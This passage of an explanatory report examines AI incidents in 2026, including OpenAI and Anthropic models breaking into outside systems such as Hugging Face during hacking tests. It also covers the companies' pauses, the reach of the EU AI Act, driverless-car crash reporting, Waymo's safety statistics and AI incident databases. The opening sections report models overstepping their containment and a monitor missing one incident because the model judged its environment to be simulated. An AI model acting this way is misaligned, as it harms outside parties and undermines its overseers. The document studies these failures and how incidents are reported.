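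The two explanations are compatible. An open connection does little damage if a model is too weak to exploit what it finds, just as the mismatch in CrowdStrike's software had no effect until a new file triggered it. This kind of carelessness is old, but it led to break-ins once models became more capable. Most of the cases still look preventable with methods that existed at the time. OpenAI already had programs that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

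This kind of monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tested a new program that reviews a model's reasoning after a run, the program missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Another program, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

### More dangerous in the test than on sale

The models were in one respect more dangerous under test than they would have been in customers' hands, because testers had switched off many of the safeguards that protect the public. They did this to learn what a model could do if somebody got round those safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three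 main incidents.

Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, or about four in every 100,000, so doubling the number of runs without fixing the environment would probably have led to about twice as many harmful ones. Models still need testing before release, because otherwise customers and criminals would discover the same abilities. But tests of dangerous abilities need their own precautions, and people who want a longer test should ask what it could damage.

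### Pauses and new reviews

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company also began requiring its monitoring programs in training and tests that give tools to models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

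OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The August repairs had evidently not been enough. The paper also introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Staged release of ordinary software begins with a company's own employees. OpenAI's first review comes before that stage, which makes sense for a model that can do damage before it has any users.

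Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so the summer's events were at most an indirect cause.

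### Whether European law covers a test

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Commission judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked both companies for information about how they contain and test their models. It was still assessing their replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

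The companies may have a strong defence in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act. As quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, it says the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the law. But people familiar with the European Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

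The exemption fits some of the models better than others. OpenAI described its research model as "pre-release" but did not describe GPT-5.6 Sol that way, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. If so, testing it is harder to count as an activity before release.

The argument for exempting research is also weaker here than usual. It depends on the condition Krohn and Weyer describe, that mistakes stay in the laboratory, but these mistakes reached other people's computers.

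### An easier kind of risk

Parson counted risks that arise in research among the easier kinds to control, and the events of 2026 partly support this. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of its review, and the British institute ended its incident within about an hour of noticing it, both faster than any car company could have withdrawn leaded petrol from use worldwide.

But the biologists and physicists in Parson's examples examined the danger before anything went wrong, and public bodies funded most of their work. The AI companies were testing their models for hacking ability, so they knew the models might have it, and still relied largely on the test environment to contain them. The companies also compete, so one that pauses alone may fall behind.

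Such models may become harder to control as more organisations gain access to them. OpenAI expects other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. A handful of companies can agree on testing rules and check their old records, but nobody could ask the same of everyone who tests a downloaded model at home.

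## Who reports the harm: driverless-car crash reports and AI incident databases

The public learned of the break-ins of 2026 because one victim announced an attack, some companies searched their records and published what they found, and reporters asked about the rest. By contrast, American companies have had to report driverless-car crashes to the government since 2021. For most other AI products, outsiders depend on the news to learn of harm.

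### What companies must report after a crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, issued its standing order on crash reports in June 2021. The order applies to automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and to driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Before then, NHTSA relied on quarterly reports in which carmakers had to mention a death only if somebody was already blaming a defect. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* explains that those reports did not identify which cars had automation.

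NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and the deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- The company has five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing.
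- For less serious crashes of automated driving systems, the company has until the 15th of the next month. It must report damage above $1,000, and smaller damage if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives any allegation of such a crash, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. A company therefore cannot delay a report by declining to investigate. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

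Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. They complained that staff had to be on call every weekend, and NHTSA conceded that its own follow-up often began several days later. It now expects about 9,600 reports a year from around 110 companies.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions, and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

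In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, federal prosecutors later described what Cruise told NHTSA. On a video call the morning after the crash, employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that included the dragging, but that part did not play. That afternoon, Cruise filed its one-day report, which was supposed to describe events after the crash but also left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the written account in its ten-day report.

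Technical trouble explains some of this, but it cannot explain two written reports. InsideEVs quotes an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that connection problems affected all but one of Cruise's first meetings with officials that day. Cruise paid for the investigation, which described an adversarial attitude to regulators among its executives, according to Welch (2024) in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that GM was also a client of the law firm, and that the firm's report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

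On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging when the two met. The department wrote in its order that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise described the dragging in an updated report to NHTSA the following month, according to the American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers.

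Cruise then recalled its driving software. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to meet with the agency every quarter, according to Claims Journal's *GM’s Cruise Gets More Oversight After Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024). It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The car recorded this harm and Cruise's staff knew about it by the next morning, so nobody had to discover it. The reporting system failed to produce accurate written reports, but it made the omission a crime. NHTSA had the video from the first day and could compare it with the reports. The two fines were small for a company of GM's size, and losing the permits hurt the business far more. The case gives little reason to regret the longer reporting deadline introduced in 2025, since Cruise left out the same fact after one day and after ten.

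### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Cruise's main rival, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. It has since grown much faster, and in September 2026 it completed 1.5 million rides in California alone, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

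Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without anyone at the wheel, and compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, makes a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024. The table shows both comparisons. Its counts are calculated from the published rates and percentages. Its rough intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact.

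| Type of crash | Driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Bad enough to report to the police (IIHS) | About 50 million | 64 | About 200 | 68% (59% to 75%) |

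The result has stayed stable as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. IIHS found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction was only 48%. According to *Rise of the machines*, the abstract of the IIHS study, driverless cars were seldom the striking vehicle.

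The size of the benefit depends on the human drivers chosen for comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crash and different years. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. This is reasonable, but the result then depends on how well the weighting works. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be about 74%.

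The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so Waymo has not shown that its cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The company replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober people drive.

A less familiar problem is that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard. A robotaxi may therefore drive about two miles for each mile it carries a passenger, while someone driving to work drives only one. If so, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% per mile driven to about 64% per mile with a passenger. An empty car also has nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag figures show the same 82% reduction,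 which supports Waymo's answer.

Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. By the rule of three, even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would not rule out a rate of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Americans have roughly one road death per 100 million miles.

None of these objections eliminates the benefit, which strengthens the case against waiting for perfect cars. Waymo cites a study by RAND, a research institute, in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument depends on knowing that the cars are already safer, but the American order does not require companies to report the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise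 cars and 89 involving Waymo's, but could not tell which fleet crashed more often per mile because Cruise had not published its driverless miles.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* partly avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, the cars are relatively good at intersections. But a company's cars could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers and still have twice as many of each type.

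### Dangerous driving without a crash

Crash reports can reveal some software faults and miss others, as two of Waymo's recalls in 2025 show. In May, Waymo recalled software that could let its cars run into gates and chains, a kind of fault that causes repeated minor crashes. In December, it recalled its software again because cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A car can do that many times without hitting anyone, so there may be no crash to report. In Austin, the school district found the violations using cameras on its buses.

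In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A stationary robotaxi that delays an ambulance may harm the patient without a collision. The Trump administration was already preparing rules for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

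### Databases built from the news

No regulator collects reports on chatbots, image generators and hiring programs in this way. The best-known substitute is the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a case. By October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. Abraham, Chen and colleagues warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) that the database has too few minor events and too many famous ones because it records what the media cover.

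Driverless cars offer a way to check how much an AI incident database misses. Abraham and colleagues found 75 driverless-car incidents in the database from July 2014 to February 2025. IIHS, using the mandatory crash reports, counted 736 separate crashes on American roads with the automation switched on, in only about four years. The two sources define an incident differently, but the database clearly contains only a small part of what happened. The cases it does include are those that attracted reporters' interest, with an average of 7.5 reports per driverless-car incident, compared with 4.4 across the whole database.

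The reports on driverless cars arrived an average of 170 days after the event. A few very old cases may have raised this average. But if delays of several months are common, the latest months in the database will always look safer than they were.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles and uses AI to summarise and classify them. The software can get a case badly wrong. The summary in OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic breaking into other companies' systems. The explanation below it classifies the event as a "hazard", meaning a possible future harm, on the grounds that the article describes no actual harm. A count of events labelled as incidents would therefore leave out the break-ins.

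Databases and the press can also amplify each other. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post on the AI Incident Database's website about fraud using deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people. Four days after the post appeared, the *Guardian* ran an article on it with "study finds" in the headline.

### What a rising count can mean

The number of reports $N$ depends on three quantities:

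$$N = M \times r \times q,$$

where $M$ is how much people use a product, $r$ is the number of harmful events per unit of use, and $q$ is the share of those events that somebody reports. Suppose that use doubles in a year and that, after a famous lawsuit, the share of events reported rises from 10% to 15%. The number of reports triples although the product is exactly as dangerous as before. If people grow bored with a subject and stop reporting it, the count can also fall while the product gets worse.

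For Waymo's cars, outsiders know $M$, and $q$ should be close to 1 for injury crashes, so they can calculate $r$. The number of crashes alone is misleading when a fleet is growing. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, as many as in the whole period that IIHS studied, so its crash count would have risen steeply even if each mile was as safe as before. NHTSA's totals are also hard to compare over time, because in 2025 it stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes.

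Companies sometimes publish how many people use their chatbots, but nobody knows $q$, so a rising count cannot show that chatbots are becoming more harmful. Reports of drug reactions and faulty medical devices have the same weakness. One well-documented case may still establish that a product can do a particular kind of harm.

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for use, delay and publicity with statistical models, and concluded that the models could not measure risk. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from how many people had bookmarked the most popular free tools on GitHub, a site for programmers. They propose that panels of experts instead place each type of harm in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", as health officials do in an epidemic. Officials could then act without waiting for exact figures. But the experts would be reading the same news,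 so any harm reporters had missed would still look rare to them.

### Who noticed, and who told the public

Six well-known cases give an idea of how differently news of harm gets out.

| Case | Who recognised it first | How the public learned | Time from the first event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis program misses most cases | Researchers at a customer's hospital | Their published study | About 3 years |
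| Cruise's car drags a pedestrian | Cruise | California's suspension order | 22 days |
| ChatGPT flatters its users | Users | Users' posts | About 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | Its own announcement | 5 days |
| Claude enters outside systems | Anthropic | Its own report | 3–4 months |
| Gemini enters outside systems | Google | Questions from *The Wall Street Journal* | About 4 months |

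The users and the victim in these cases made the harm public within days. In the three cases where the company that ran the product knew first, the public found out between three weeks and four months later, and in two of them only because a regulator or a newspaper revealed it. Six cases are too few to show how common each route to disclosure is. They also leave out the most worrying kind of case, in which a company notices a harm and nobody else ever finds out.

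### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Two recent laws extend mandatory reporting to AI in general. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, companies that make high-risk systems must tell national authorities about a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. They have 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

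California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that only exposes a company's data may not qualify. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office is to publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. IIHS could check Waymo's claims because NHTSA publishes individual crash reports, but a yearly total would not allow this.

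Both laws also leave the main problem with $q$ unsolved, because a company can report only what it knows. A carmaker is very unlikely to miss a crash that sets off its car's airbags, but a chatbot company may not know that a conversation ended badly.

People outside the companies can supply some of the missing knowledge. SB 53 requires the state to give the public, as well as companies, a way to report critical incidents. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a wider system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, including flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. Researchers would fill in a standard form, companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test their products in good faith, and a central body would pass each report to every developer likely to have the same flaw. Software companies have long handled security bugs in a similar way. But a company may receive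 thousands of trivial reports and overlook an important one, and publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers.

Such reports would have more effect if AI laws copied NHTSA's definition of when a company has learned of a crash. The time a company has to report harm would then start when it received a credible message from a user or researcher, even if its own staff had not yet confirmed the harm.
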